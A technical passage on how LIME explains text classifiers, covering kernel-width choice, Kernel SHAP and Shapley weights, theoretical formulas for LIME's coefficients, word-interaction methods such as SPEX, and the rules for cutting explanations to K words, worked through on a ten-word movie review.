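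In *OptiLIME*, Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) treat the choice of kernel width as a trade-off. In their experiments, widening the kernel made repeated explanations agree more closely but lowered R squared, the share of the variation in the classifier's scores that the surrogate reproduces. The user sets a minimum R squared, and their program searches for the largest width that reaches it. They chose 0.9 for a medical dataset of 14,407 people, and the two people whose explanations they present needed different widths, so a single default is hard to defend even within one dataset.

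Kopper recommends the smallest width that gives stable coefficients, which can be very different from the width OptiLIME chooses. If the surrogate fits well over a wide range of widths, OptiLIME chooses the top of that range and Kopper's rule chooses the bottom. For a word like "came", the sign of its coefficient could depend on which rule the user followed. Kopper also warns against relying on fit alone, since a kernel that covers little more than one point will nearly always produce an excellent fit.

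Visani and colleagues found that fit improves as the kernel narrows, which seems to contradict the paradox of small bandwidth. The ridge penalty probably explains the difference. They argue that LIME doesn't need one, because the classifier's scores contain no random noise, and they show that the penalty distorts the fit most at small widths. Gaudel et al. report the collapse to zero with the penalty in place. Their s-LIME adjusts the neighbourhood for each input until the linear model is both stable and a good fit, according to *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026).

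*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) addresses a different problem, the queries LIME wastes on texts that hardly count. It keeps the user's bandwidth but builds it into the sampling, so that LIME makes mostly nearby texts and counts them all equally. For the ten-word review at the default bandwidth, about 1,080 of 5,000 texts would lose one word and only about 26 would lose nine. The explanation converges to the same answer as before, so a bandwidth that gives "came" the wrong sign would still do so.

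Tan and colleagues motivate this by showing that weights can almost vanish. With a width of 0.25 and 20 features, an input missing half of them gets a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. They work mainly with images and use a distance that grows with the number of deletions. The text software uses cosine distance, which gives a weight of 0.50 for the same loss, so ordinary LIME for text doesn't have this problem at its default setting.

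Their appendix reports an experiment with 100 IMDb film reviews, in which GLIME's lists were more stable than LIME's across the bandwidths tested, especially the small ones. Their formula deletes each word with a probability of 1/(1 + e^(1/σ²)), which is about one in nine million when the bandwidth σ is 0.25. A sample of 2,048 copies of a review with 150 distinct words would usually contain no deletions. If their program follows the formula, repeated runs at such small bandwidths could agree simply because the classifier received the same text every time.

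More recent work hasn't settled how to choose the kernel. *Which LIME should I trust?*, a 2025 survey, lists several methods that adapt the kernel automatically and one, ExplainExplore, that lets the user adjust it while reading the explanation. The survey classes OptiLIME as suitable for text, tables and images, but Visani and colleagues tested it on a one-variable curve and medical records. *Green LIME* (2025) points out that a highly non-linear classifier calls for a narrow kernel, but a user with a black-box classifier doesn't know how non-linear it is. *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) finds no widely accepted criterion for real data.

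*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) changes the surrogate instead. Its method, HF-LIME, had a lower error than LIME at every width tested from 0.1 to 4, and reduced the error by 64.8% on average. In *Regional Explanations* (2026), a slight change of bandwidth considerably changed LIME's coefficients for a random forest trained on German credit records.

Nearly all of these tests use tables of numbers, and their widths don't carry over to text. LIME for tables uses straight-line distance, which tends to grow with the number of columns, so the default width grows too, whereas cosine distance between presence vectors never exceeds 1. The trade-off between stability and locality should still apply to text. Trying several widths takes little computation there, because changing the width alters the weights but not the perturbed texts. A program can store the classifier's scores and refit the surrogate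 without new queries, and it needs fresh samples only to check stability.

### Kernel SHAP's weights

Kernel SHAP, the version of SHAP closest to LIME, doesn't weight the perturbed texts by closeness. If m is the number of words that remain, the weight of a text is

π = (d − 1) / (C(d, m) · m · (d − m))

where C(d, m) is the number of ways to choose m words out of d. With ten words there are ten ways to keep nine of them, so a text that has lost one word has a weight of 9/(10 × 9 × 1), or 0.1. There are 252 ways to keep five, and each of those texts has a weight of 9/(252 × 5 × 5), or about 0.0014. A text with only one word left has the same weight as a text with only one word missing, 70 times that of a text with half its words.

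The table also compares the total weight on each number of deletions. The Kernel SHAP totals include every possible text once, and the LIME totals combine the uniform draw with the default bandwidth.

| Words removed out of ten | Kernel SHAP weight per text | Share of Kernel SHAP's total | Share of LIME's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1000 | 19.6% | 21.7% |
| 2 | 0.0125 | 11.0% | 20.3% |
| 3 | 0.0036 | 8.4% | 17.9% |
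| 4 | 0.0018 | 7.4% | 14.7% |
| 5 | 0.0014 | 7.1% | 11.1% |
| 6 | 0.0018 | 7.4% | 7.5% |
| 7 | 0.0036 | 8.4% | 4.3% |
| 8 | 0.0125 | 11.0% | 1.9% |
| 9 | 0.1000 | 19.6% | 0.5% |

The formula divides by zero for the full review and the empty text, so Kernel SHAP gives both texts infinite weight, which forces the surrogate to match the classifier exactly on them. The ten word weights must therefore add up to 0.65 − 0.30 = 0.35. LIME does not require this. The formula is designed to make the word weights equal to Shapley values, which divide that total among the words according to fairness rules. Tan and colleagues note that LIME's choice of weights often breaks those rules.

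Kernel SHAP has no bandwidth to choose, which removes one source of arbitrary results. But it relies heavily on single-word texts such as "acting" or "plot", which carry about a fifth of its total weight and almost none of LIME's. The example classifier scores these texts correctly, but the objection that deleting words leaves unnatural text applies to them more than to any others.

### Distances that use meaning

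If distance is measured by counting deletions, removing "not" changes a text as much as removing "overall". *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) raises the related concern that cosine distance on a bag of words may not match how a neural classifier represents texts internally. Two texts that share most of their words could still be far apart in the classifier's representation. Measuring distance in that representation would avoid this problem, but a black-box method has no access to it.

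Closeness can instead be measured with sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate neural network computes for each text. Texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. LIME-LLM, the method that fills gaps with a language model, averages the cosine similarity between bags of words and the cosine similarity between sentence embeddings, and uses that average as the weight. Without an exponential kernel, the weights fall slowly as texts become less similar to the original. This suits a method that uses only 20 texts per explanation, because a narrow kernel could leave too few texts with substantial weight. Mihaila and colleagues changed both the perturbed texts and the weighting, so their comparison with LIME doesn't show how much the new distance contributed.

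An earlier method, ALIME, measures distance with an autoencoder. Tan and colleagues warn that perturbed inputs can land far from the original in the autoencoder's space, which again makes their weights tiny. In their image experiments, ALIME was more stable than LIME but less stable than GLIME.

Suppose an embedding did recognise that the review means something different without "not", and the kernel gave all texts without that word very little weight. "Great" would keep its weight of 0.35. "Bad" would appear mostly alongside "not", so its weight would rise from 0.13 towards 0.20, while the weight of "not" would stay near 0.13. The classifier's formula treats "bad" and "not" identically, so the difference between their weights would come entirely from the embedding. The fit would also have fewer effective texts for estimating the weight of "not", the word whose removal changes the meaning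 most.

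## Fitting the linear model and reading its weights

Once LIME has a score and a proximity weight for every perturbed text, it fits the linear surrogate. For the example review, this means choosing eleven numbers: a constant β₀ and a weight βⱼ for each of the ten words. LIME chooses the values that minimise

Σᵢ πᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼzᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ βⱼ²

Here yᵢ is the classifier's score for perturbed text i, πᵢ is that text's proximity weight, and zᵢⱼ is the entry for word j in that text's presence vector. The first sum is the weighted error from LIME's objective, and the term with λ is the ridge penalty.

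The software sets the penalty λ to 1. Mardaoui and Garreau leave it out of their analysis because it is small next to a sum over 5,000 texts. For the ten-word review at the default bandwidth, the penalty shrinks the differences between word weights by about 0.2% with 5,000 perturbed texts, about 10% with 100, and about 18% with 50. When Mardaoui and Garreau ran LIME with 50 texts on a linear classifier, the weights tended to be smaller than their theory predicted, and they suspect the penalty is the cause.

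### Where the weights settle

LIME draws its perturbed texts at random, so the weights vary between runs. As the number of perturbed texts grows, the weights converge to fixed values, and Mardaoui and Garreau derived formulas for these values. The formulas cover every word in the text, before LIME cuts the list to K words.

The calculation is manageable because LIME treats all words alike when it deletes them. In a large sample, "not" and "bad" survive together as often as "slow" and "scene" do. Let α_p be the average proximity weight over all perturbed texts, counting it as zero for any text that has lost one of p chosen words. With a very wide bandwidth, every proximity weight is 1, and α_p is the share of perturbed texts that still contain all p words:

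α_p = (d − p) / ((p + 1)d)

For ten words, α₀ = 1, α₁ = 0.45, α₂ = 0.267 and α₃ = 0.175. The theory holds for any bandwidth, but the wide limit keeps the arithmetic short. Four more numbers follow from these:

- c = (d − 1)α₀α₂ − dα₁² + α₀α₁ = 0.825
- σ₁ = −α₁ = −0.45
- σ₂ = ((d − 2)α₀α₂ − (d − 1)α₁² + α₀α₁) / (α₁ − α₂) = 4.15
- σ₃ = (α₁² − α₀α₂) / (α₁ − α₂) = −0.35

The weight of word j is then

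βⱼ = (1/c) · [σ₁E(πf) + σ₂E(πzⱼf) + σ₃ Σₖ E(πzₖf)]

where E stands for the average over perturbed texts and the last sum runs over all the other words. The classifier f enters this formula only through averages of its scores. So if one classifier's score is the sum of two others' scores, its word weights are the sums of theirs. Mardaoui and Garreau confirmed this with two random forests, up to sampling noise. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, so LIME's explanation of the forest is the average of its explanations of the trees.

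This rule applies to the score that LIME explains, which is usually a probability. A logistic classifier adds up one coefficient per word and converts the total into a probability with a nonlinear function, so the rule holds for the total but not for the probability. The rule can also fail once LIME selects K words, because the best words for the combined classifier may not be the best for its parts.

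### One word, or several together

If a classifier returns 1 when a certain word is present and 0 otherwise, LIME gives that word a weight of 1 and every other word a weight of 0. This holds at any bandwidth, because the surrogate can match such a classifier exactly. This result explains the terms for "great", "slow", "weak" and "acting" in the example.

Mardaoui and Garreau also solved the case of a classifier that returns 1 only when p particular words are all present. Each of those words gets

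(1/c) · [(σ₁ + σ₂ + (p − 1)σ₃)α_p + (d − p)σ₃α_{p+1}]

and every other word in the text gets

(1/c) · [(σ₁ + pσ₃)α_p + (σ₂ + (d − p − 1)σ₃)α_{p+1}]

(Anyone checking this against the paper should know that it labels the one-word case p = 0, when the formulas need p = 1. It also uses σ₂ + σ₃ for the difference between the two weights, where σ₂ − σ₃ is correct.)

For "not AND bad", p is 2. The formulas give "not" and "bad" weights of 0.403/0.825 = 0.489 each, and the other eight words −0.011 each. The classifier adds 0.20 when both "not" and "bad" are present, so we multiply these weights by 0.20 to get 0.098 and −0.002. Adding the terms for single words gives the complete list of weights.

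| Word | Term in the classifier | LIME weight, wide bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| great | +0.35 | 0.348 |
| slow | −0.15 | −0.152 |
| weak | −0.10 | −0.102 |
| not | +0.20 with "bad" | 0.098 |
| bad | +0.20 with "not" | 0.098 |
| acting | +0.05 | 0.048 |
| overall, plot, final, scene | none | −0.002 each |

At the default bandwidth, "not" and "bad" get 0.131 each, and the other weights change by less than 0.001.

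If the classifier returns 1 when both words of a pair are present and 0 otherwise, each word gets a weight of about 0.5. For a long text, about a third of the perturbed texts contain both words, a third contain one of them and a third contain neither. The best straight line through the scores for these three cases rises by 0.5 for each word present. It also predicts a score above 0 when only one word is present, although the classifier returns 0.

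In the wide limit, a word in the condition has a weight 6/((p + 1)(p + 2)) higher than a word outside it, where p is the number of words in the condition, however long the text is. The difference is 0.5 for two words, 0.3 for three, 0.2 for four and 0.14 for five. Each word of a fixed five-word phrase therefore gets a small weight, even when the phrase alone decides the prediction.

Mardaoui and Garreau tested the theory on a classifier that returns 1 if a restaurant review contains "food" or both "about" and "everything". Over 100 runs with default settings, LIME's weights closely matched the predictions, and "food" got the largest weight. The formulas give "food" a weight of 0.7, and "about" and "everything" 0.2 each, in the wide limit for a long text.

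Words the classifier ignores get weights near zero, but not exactly zero. For tables of numbers, an earlier analysis proved that LIME gives unused columns zero weight. Mardaoui and Garreau couldn't prove the same for text, and it isn't true, since "scene" gets −0.002. In the wide limit, this leftover weight arises because every perturbed text in their model loses at least one word. If losing none were as likely as losing any other number, "scene" would get exactly zero. The leftover weight also shrinks quickly as texts get longer. For a pair of words in a 30-word text, the −0.011 shrinks to −0.001.

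### Weights as comparisons of average scores

For a long text and a wide bandwidth, the general formula simplifies to

βⱼ ≈ 3 · (average score when word j is present − the same average taken over all words)

The factor of 3 is needed because when one word is present, any other word is also present about two thirds of the time. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if "great" is present and 0 otherwise. Its average score is 1 when "great" is present and about 2/3 when a given other word is present. Multiplying the difference of 1/3 by 3 gives "great" the correct weight of 1.

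Ten words are too few for this shortcut to be accurate. It gives "great" 0.385 instead of 0.348 and "plot" −0.043 instead of −0.002, which would rank "plot" above "acting" (0.018) by size. The shortcut is more useful for understanding what a weight means. A large positive weight means that the classifier scores texts with the word higher, on average, than texts with a typical other word, where most of the texts averaged over have lost much of their content.

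Mardaoui and Garreau used the same averages to study linear classifiers built on TF-IDF features. Suppose a word occurs m times in a document, and N_w of the N documents in the collection contain it. Its raw value is m · (log((N + 1)/(N_w + 1)) + 1). Dividing by the square root of the sum of all the squared raw values in the document gives the TF-IDF value. The classifier multiplies each word's TF-IDF value by a coefficient λⱼ and adds up the results. They found that LIME's weight is roughly

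βⱼ ≈ 1.36 · λⱼ · (TF-IDF value of word j in the original text)

The factor is above 1 because deleting words raises the TF-IDF values of those that remain. In perturbed texts that contain a given word, the deletions remove a third of the squared total on average, which raises the word's value by a factor of about 1/√(2/3), or 1.22. In texts that also contain a second given word, the factor is 1/√(3/4), or 1.15. Combining them gives 3 × 1.22 − 2 × 1.15, or about 1.36.

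LIME would rank words by what each adds to the original score if the factor of 1.36 applied to every word. The evidence that it does is a close match over 100 runs on a review with 29 distinct words. But Mardaoui and Garreau drew the coefficients from a normal distribution, and if it was centred on zero, positive and negative coefficients would largely have cancelled out. Their formula ignores a small error for each pair of words, and these errors can add up when most coefficients have the same sign. For a long text whose words all have equal TF-IDF values, the weight in the wide limit is (1.6λⱼ − 0.8λ̄) times the TF-IDF value, where λ̄ is the average coefficient. The factor is therefore 1.6 if the coefficients average zero and 0.8 if they are all equal.

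If the average coefficient is positive, LIME gives a negative weight to a word whose coefficient in the classifier is zero. This weight is faithful to the classifier, because deleting the word raises the score by increasing the TF-IDF values of the other words. A developer who looked up the coefficient might mistake the weight for an error.

### A classifier with attention

Attention is a part of many neural language models that gives each word a share of a fixed total and uses these shares to average the words' numerical representations. Developers often present the shares as an explanation, since they seem to show which words the model used. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, derived LIME's weights for a classifier with one attention layer followed by a linear layer. With a wide bandwidth and a long text in which no word repeats, a word's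 weight is approximately

(3/2) · (a · u − a′ · u′)

Here a is the word's attention share, and u is the value, positive or negative, that the linear layer computes from the word's representation. The symbols a′ and u′ are the same quantities for the placeholder that replaces a deleted word, with a′ taken from a text made up only of placeholders. If the model has several sets of attention shares, the formula averages over them.

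A large attention share doesn't guarantee a large LIME weight. If u is zero, the later layer discards the word, however much attention it received. Attention shares are also never negative, so they can't show that a word counted against the prediction. In one sentiment example, "popular" had the largest average attention share, but LIME and the gradient-based methods didn't rank it first.

Under the formula, a word gets a weight near zero if its product of share and value is close to the placeholder's, even when both products are large. Lopardo and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the placeholder carefully.

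The factor of 3/2 is harder to accept. The theorem assumes that the text is much shorter than the maximum length the model can process, with placeholders filling the remaining positions. Replacing one word then has almost the same effect regardless of the other words, so the score is close to a sum of one term per word. LIME returns the terms of such a sum without an extra factor. The formula is probably a better guide to what the weights depend on than to their exact size. Lopardo and colleagues report that it matches LIME's output well on real reviews, including those with repeated words, but they caution that the result may not hold for models with many layers.

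### Shapley values for the same review

Kernel SHAP is designed to produce Shapley values, which come from game theory. If we start with no words and add the words of a text one at a time, each addition can change the score. A word's Shapley value is the change in score when that word is added, averaged over all possible orders of adding the words.

Adding "great" always raises the score by 0.35, so its value is 0.35. Adding "bad" raises the score by 0.20 if "not" is already present, which is true in half of the orders, and otherwise has no effect, so its value is 0.10. "Not" also has a value of 0.10, "slow" has −0.15, "weak" has −0.10 and "acting" has 0.05. The other four words have a value of exactly zero.

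These values are within about 0.002 of LIME's in the wide limit, but the two methods agree this closely only when the combination is a pair. When a bonus requires p words, each word's Shapley value is 1/p of the bonus. With five words, each word gets 0.20 of the bonus, compared with about 0.14 under LIME.

The Shapley values add up to 0.35, the whole rise in the score, but LIME's weights don't. In the wide limit, they add up to 0.328 and the constant is 0.273, so the surrogate estimates 0.601 for the full review, which the classifier scores at 0.65. At the default bandwidth, the estimate is 0.625, which is still too low, so a user who treats LIME's weights as a breakdown of the score will find part of it missing.

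### What a list of single weights can't say

Suppose two other classifiers are identical to the example except in how they use "not" and "bad". One adds 0.10 for each of the two that is present, and the other adds 0.20 if at least one is present. All three classifiers give the full review 0.65.

| How "not" and "bad" raise the score | Shapley value of each | LIME weight of each, wide bandwidth | Drop when only "not" is deleted |
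|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 if both are present | 0.10 | 0.098 | 0.20 |
| 0.10 for each one present | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 if at least one is present | 0.10 | 0.102 | 0 |

The three classifiers have identical Shapley lists and nearly identical LIME lists, but removing "not" affects each classifier differently. LIME's weights differ more at the default bandwidth, where they are 0.13, 0.10 and 0.07. However, a reader sees only one classifier's list, and a weight of 0.13 for "bad" could equally well come from a classifier that adds 0.13 whenever "bad" is present.

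Some combinations of words don't appear in the list. If a classifier raised the score when exactly one of two words was present, both words would have a Shapley value of zero, even though the score depended on them.

This problem can occur even when the overall fit is good. If all 1,024 versions of the review count equally, the best linear surrogate reproduces 95% of the variation in the example classifier's scores. Most of the variation comes from "great", so a mistake about "not" and "bad" lowers the fit only slightly.

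Giving the surrogate a weight for each pair of words as well would fix this in a short text, but the number of pairs grows quickly with length. The ten-word review has 45 pairs, and the fit would recover the classifier's formula exactly, with 0.20 for "not" and "bad" together and nothing for either alone. A text with 100 distinct words has 4,950 pairs, so LIME would have to estimate 5,051 numbers, including the constant and the single-word weights, from its 5,000 texts. Weights for combinations of three words would add another 161,700.

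### Searching for combinations of words

Most of these combinations probably have no effect, so a method could search for the few that do. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress", where methods that weight single words give positive weights to both "never" and "fails". The positive weight for "never" is consistent with the classifier's score turning from positive to negative when the word is masked, but it doesn't show that "never" helps by reversing "fails".

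SPEX writes the score as a constant plus a set of terms, each with a coefficient for a word or a combination of words. A term adds its coefficient when an even number of its words are present and subtracts it when the number is odd. For the "not bad" bonus, the constant is 0.05, the coefficients of "not" and "bad" are −0.05 each, and the pair's coefficient is 0.05. With both words present, the total is 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.20. With only one word present, it is 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0. The whole review needs only eight non-zero coefficients out of a possible 1,024. Shapley values can be computed directly from these coefficients.

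SPEX finds the important coefficients without trying every combination by borrowing from error-correcting codes, which recover a message from a noisy signal. It chooses the masked texts so that each important combination leaves a recognisable pattern in the scores, then decodes the patterns. Kang and colleagues tested it with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 160 film reviews of 8 to 2,047 words. Other methods for finding combinations became too slow as the reviews got longer. On long texts across three datasets, SPEX reproduced the models' outputs up to about 20% better than methods that only give weights to single words.

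A 100-word text requires about 20,000 queries, four times LIME's default. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) got equally faithful explanations with about a tenth as many queries. They noticed that when a combination has a large coefficient, its smaller parts usually do too, as with "not" and "bad" in the example. Gradient boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, learn this kind of structure well, so ProxySPEX fits them to the scores of the masked texts and extracts the coefficients from them.

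Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with the LASSO, a linear model that sets many word weights to zero and is therefore close to LIME's surrogate. On reviews of 256 to 512 words, the LASSO's fit stopped improving as the number of masked texts grew, while ProxySPEX's kept improving. This is good evidence that combinations of words affect the classifier's output, and that more samples alone won't fix a linear surrogate. But each word in the test texts was kept or masked at random, so nearly all the texts were missing about half their words. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well either method describes the classifier's behavior on texts close to the original review.

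Both methods also explained the classifier's raw score for "positive", before it is converted to a probability. The choice of score affects which combinations appear. A logistic classifier that adds up one coefficient per word has no combinations in its raw score, but converting the score to a probability creates them, because a given change in the raw score changes a probability near 0.5 more than one near 1.

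ProxySPEX is less reliable when a combination matters but its parts don't, as with the classifier that responds when exactly one of two words is present. Butler and colleagues also concede that combinations are harder to understand than single weights. They needed about 200 coefficients to keep the full fit on their film reviews and image captions, far more than the ten words LIME reports by default.

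## Cutting the list down to K words

The full fit gives every word of the example review a weight. To report only K words, LIME must choose which to keep. The best set is the one whose own linear surrogate comes closest to the classifier's scores. Because a word's usefulness depends on the other words in the set, an exact search generally has to compare every set of K words. Ribeiro and colleagues call that intractable and use a shortcut. The software offers that shortcut and two others. All three reuse the stored scores, so they need no new queries to the classifier.

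### The lasso path

Ribeiro and colleagues' shortcut, K-LASSO, begins with the lasso, a linear fit that minimises

Σᵢ πᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼzᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|

The lasso penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values, rather than the sum of their squares as ridge does, and this makes many of the weights exactly zero. If λ is large enough, every weight is zero. As λ falls, words enter the model one after another, and their weights at every λ make up the lasso path. K-LASSO follows the path until K words have non-zero weights, then replaces the lasso's weights for those words with new ones fitted by ordinary least squares.

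The second fit is necessary because the lasso makes the weights too small. Suppose all perturbed texts of the example review count equally. "Great" enters first, and its weight is only 0.25 when the next word is about to enter. Least squares on "great" alone gives 0.34.

At that point "slow", "not" and "bad" all qualify at the same value of λ, so sampling noise determines which of them enter a list of three. "Great", "slow" and "not" account for 85% of the variation in the scores, while "great", "not" and "bad" account for 75%.

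The software's version starts at the other end of the path, where λ is smallest, and increases λ until it finds a model with at most K words. If two words enter together, there may be no model with exactly K words, and the user gets a shorter list.

### Forward selection and largest weights

Forward selection builds the list one word at a time. The program fits a separate surrogate for each word, keeps the word with the highest R squared, then tries each remaining word alongside it, and repeats this until it has K words. Choosing six words from 100 distinct words takes 585 fits, and choosing ten takes 955. LIME's documentation warns that this method takes a lot of computation when K is high.

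In the first round for the review, "great" alone reproduces 70% of the variation. "Not" and "bad" reproduce 15% each and "acting" 9%. "Plot", which the classifier ignores, reproduces 4%, compared with 0.5% for "slow". Texts that contain "plot" have usually lost fewer words, so they are more likely to contain "great". The same is true of texts that contain "slow", but there the higher chance of containing "great" offsets most of the drop in score that "slow" causes. Once "great" is in the model, adding "slow" improves the fit the most, to 79%.

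The third shortcut, largest weights, fits one surrogate to all the words and keeps the K words whose weights are furthest from zero. It needs only one fit, no matter how large K is.

After choosing the words by any of these rules, the software refits the surrogate using only those words, with its usual ridge penalty of 1. It then sorts the list by the new weights and also returns the R squared of this final fit.

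By default, the software uses forward selection if K is 6 or less and largest weights if K is 7 or more. The December 2025 release of the manual for the R version, *LIME*, gives the same rule. The default K is 10, so a user who doesn't change the settings gets largest weights. Users get the K-LASSO of the 2016 paper only if they select it.

### How much of the score K words reproduce

The table compares forward selection with keeping the words with the largest weights, using the example review. All perturbed texts are weighted equally, and there is no ridge penalty. "Not" and "bad" are interchangeable to the classifier, so "bad" could appear where the table lists "not".

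| K | Largest weights | R squared | Forward selection | R squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | great | 0.701 | great | 0.701 |
| 2 | great, slow | 0.788 | great, slow | 0.788 |
| 3 | great, slow, weak | 0.809 | great, slow, not | 0.845 |
| 4 | great, slow, weak, not | 0.880 | great, slow, not, bad | 0.886 |
| 5 | great, slow, weak, not, bad | 0.934 | great, slow, not, bad, weak | 0.934 |
| 6 | the same five and acting | 0.945 | the same five and acting | 0.945 |
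| 10 | all words | 0.945 | all words | 0.945 |

The four words the classifier ignores add almost nothing. The missing 5.5% is the part of the "not bad" bonus that separate word weights can't reproduce.

At K = 3, one rule selects "weak" and the other selects "not". In the full fit, "weak" has a slightly larger weight in absolute value (−0.102 compared with 0.098), but "not" is more useful in a list of three because it can also account for some of the effect of the missing "bad". "Acting" would do exactly as well as "weak" in third place, although its term in the classifier is half the size. At the default bandwidth, the two rules select the same words for every K up to 6, because "not" and "bad" have weights of 0.131 and rank above "weak".

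The R squared values follow from the averages that Mardaoui and Garreau call α₁ and α₂. Let v = α₁ − α₁² = 0.2475 be the variance of one word's presence, and c = α₂ − α₁² = 0.0642 the covariance between the presences of two words. Let rⱼ be the covariance between word j's presence and the score, and V = 0.0414 the variance of the score. A set of K words then has

R² = [Σ rⱼ² − c/(v + (K − 1)c) · (Σ rⱼ)²] / ((v − c)V)

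where both sums run over the words in the set. The values of r are 0.0848 for "great", 0.0390 for "not" and "bad", 0.0298 for "acting", 0.0206 for each of the four ignored words, 0.0023 for "weak" and −0.0069 for "slow".

This formula makes the exact search much easier than it is for a general linear model. If all but one of the words in a set are fixed, R squared is highest when the last word has either the highest or the lowest r still available. The best set therefore combines some words from the top of the ranking by r with some from the bottom, which leaves only K + 1 sets to compare. For K = 3 these are:

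- "great", "not" and "bad", with an R squared of 0.751
- "great", "not" and "slow", with 0.845
- "great", "weak" and "slow", with 0.809
- "slow", "weak" and one ignored word, with 0.057

Forward selection found the best of these, and it also finds the best set for every other K up to 6. For ten words out of 100, the method would compare 11 sets instead of 17 trillion. It works because LIME deletes all words in the same way, so every pair of words has the same covariance. In a sample of 5,000 texts the covariances differ slightly, so the result would be close to the best set but not guaranteed to be the best. The software doesn't offer this method.

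### Why the weights change when the list gets shorter

Cutting the list also changes the weights of the remaining words. The table shows the weights a user would see under the largest-weights rule, again with all texts weighted equally.

| Word | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 4 | K = 5 | K = 6 | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.375 | 0.388 | 0.368 | 0.353 | 0.347 | 0.348 |
| slow | −0.125 | −0.112 | −0.132 | −0.147 | −0.153 | −0.152 |
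| weak | | −0.062 | −0.082 | −0.097 | −0.103 | −0.102 |
| not | | | 0.118 | 0.103 | 0.097 | 0.098 |
| bad | | | | 0.103 | 0.097 | 0.098 |
| acting | | | | | 0.047 | 0.048 |

Refitting changes the weights because of how LIME samples. It first draws the number of words to delete, so words tend to survive or disappear together. "Bad" is present in 45% of all the perturbed texts but in 59% of those that contain "not", and the correlation between the presences of any two words is 0.26. When "bad" is not on the list, the texts that contain it still have higher scores, and the surrogate's weights for the other words absorb part of that difference because their presence partly predicts whether "bad" is there. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. If LIME tossed a coin for each word and weighted all texts equally, the words' presences would be uncorrelated, and in a large sample refitting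 would leave the weights unchanged.

Every word on the list changes by the same amount, which is

c/(v + (K − 1)c) × (sum of the full-fit weights of the dropped words)

For K = 4, each remaining word gains a fraction, 0.146, of the dropped words' total. The dropped words are "bad" at 0.098, "acting" at 0.048 and the four ignored words at −0.002 each, for a total of 0.137. Each remaining word therefore gains 0.020, and "not" rises from 0.098 to 0.118. "Bad" supplies 0.014 of that gain and "acting" most of the rest. "Weak" also rises, from −0.102 to −0.082, so a word can seem less harmful merely because the list omits some helpful words.

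At the default bandwidth, the correlation is only 0.07 for the ten-word review, and the weight of "not" rises from 0.131 to 0.141. At the same bandwidth, the correlation is about 0.20 for a long text, which also has more words to drop, so the combined weight of the dropped words can be larger.

Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas describe the full fit, so the weights that a user sees in a short list can differ noticeably from them.

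This matters because the introduction to LIME's software encourages users to subtract weights from the predicted probability. In an example from the project's files, reproduced on uithub, a random forest gives a newsgroup post a probability of 0.57 for atheism. The six-word explanation gives "Host" a weight of 0.14 and "NNTP" 0.12, and deleting both words brings the probability close to 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31. Refitting can make this subtraction inaccurate even when the classifier is perfectly linear. If the example classifier had no "not bad" bonus and the list contained only "great", "slow" and "weak", leaving out "acting" would still shift all three weights by a little under 0.01.

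LIME for images avoids the problem by default. It fits a surrogate to all regions of the image, then displays the five that most support the class, without fitting again. A text user can do the same by turning off feature selection and reading the first K words of the full list. The weights then stay the same whatever K is, but the R squared the software returns measures the fit of the full surrogate, not of the short list.

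### From six words to seven

Because the automatic rule switches methods above K = 6, asking for a seventh word can replace some of the six already on the list. This doesn't happen in the ten-word review, because both methods choose the same six words and the classifier ignores the seventh.

Suppose instead that a long review contains twelve words that each add 0.04 to the score and three that each subtract 0.05. The classifier starts from 0.30 and ignores the other words, so the review scores 0.63. With K = 6, forward selection chooses six positive words and no negative ones, because the positive words not yet on the list have a much larger total effect than the negative ones, and each new positive word can stand in for some of the positive words still left out. With K = 7, the largest-weights rule takes all three negative words first and fills the other four places with positive words.

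The seven-word list fits worse than the six-word list. R squared falls from 0.78 to 0.70 if all texts count equally, and from 0.67 to 0.59 at the default bandwidth. Refitting also distorts the weights in the seven-word list. The eight positive words left out raise every weight by about 0.036, so the positive words get 0.076 instead of 0.04 and the negative words get −0.014 instead of −0.05. The software sorts by the new weights, so it puts the three negative words, which have the largest true effects, at the bottom.

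A bug report about a table of customer data may show the switch in practice. Lightrun's *Changing the num_features parameter in explain_instance gives very different results* describes a user who asked for five features and got five with absolute weights between 0.12 and 0.41. The user then asked for ten, expecting the original five plus five less important ones, but got ten completely different features, all with a weight of zero. Another user found that the lists grew sensibly up to six features and went wrong from seven, which is where the rule changes. The switch alone doesn't explain the zeros, because a rule that picks the largest weights shouldn't choose features with no weight. Neither user's data was available for checking.

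Anyone comparing lists of different lengths should set the selection rule by hand. If the perturbed texts stay the same, forward selection and selection by largest weights both keep the words they have already selected when K increases. The lasso can drop a word it selected earlier.

### Which rule to use

Forward selection is better when the short list has to work as a small model of the classifier, because it chooses words for how well they predict the score together. But a word may be on the list partly as a substitute for others. In the long review, someone reading the six-word list would not learn that anything counted against the prediction.

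Keeping the words with the largest weights is better for finding those with the greatest individual effects, as when a developer suspects that the classifier relies on message headers. But this method needs a reliable fit on all the words, which is a reasonable assumption with 5,000 perturbed texts and a few dozen distinct words. With only 20 perturbed texts, as in LIME-LLM, the ranking can depend heavily on the ridge penalty.

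The lasso can handle more words than texts and produces lists of every length in one run, so it suits long documents when the number of queries must be kept small. It is less suitable when it matters exactly which words are in a very short list. For the example review at the default bandwidth, "not" and "bad" enter the lasso's list slightly before "slow" in a large sample, so its list of three is "great", "not" and "bad". This list has an R squared of 0.77, compared with 0.81 for forward selection.

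### Ranking by size or by support

For text, LIME ranks words by the size of their weights, so the list can mix words that support the class with words that count against it. For images, the default display includes only supporting regions. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest this because these regions give an idea of why the model would predict the class.

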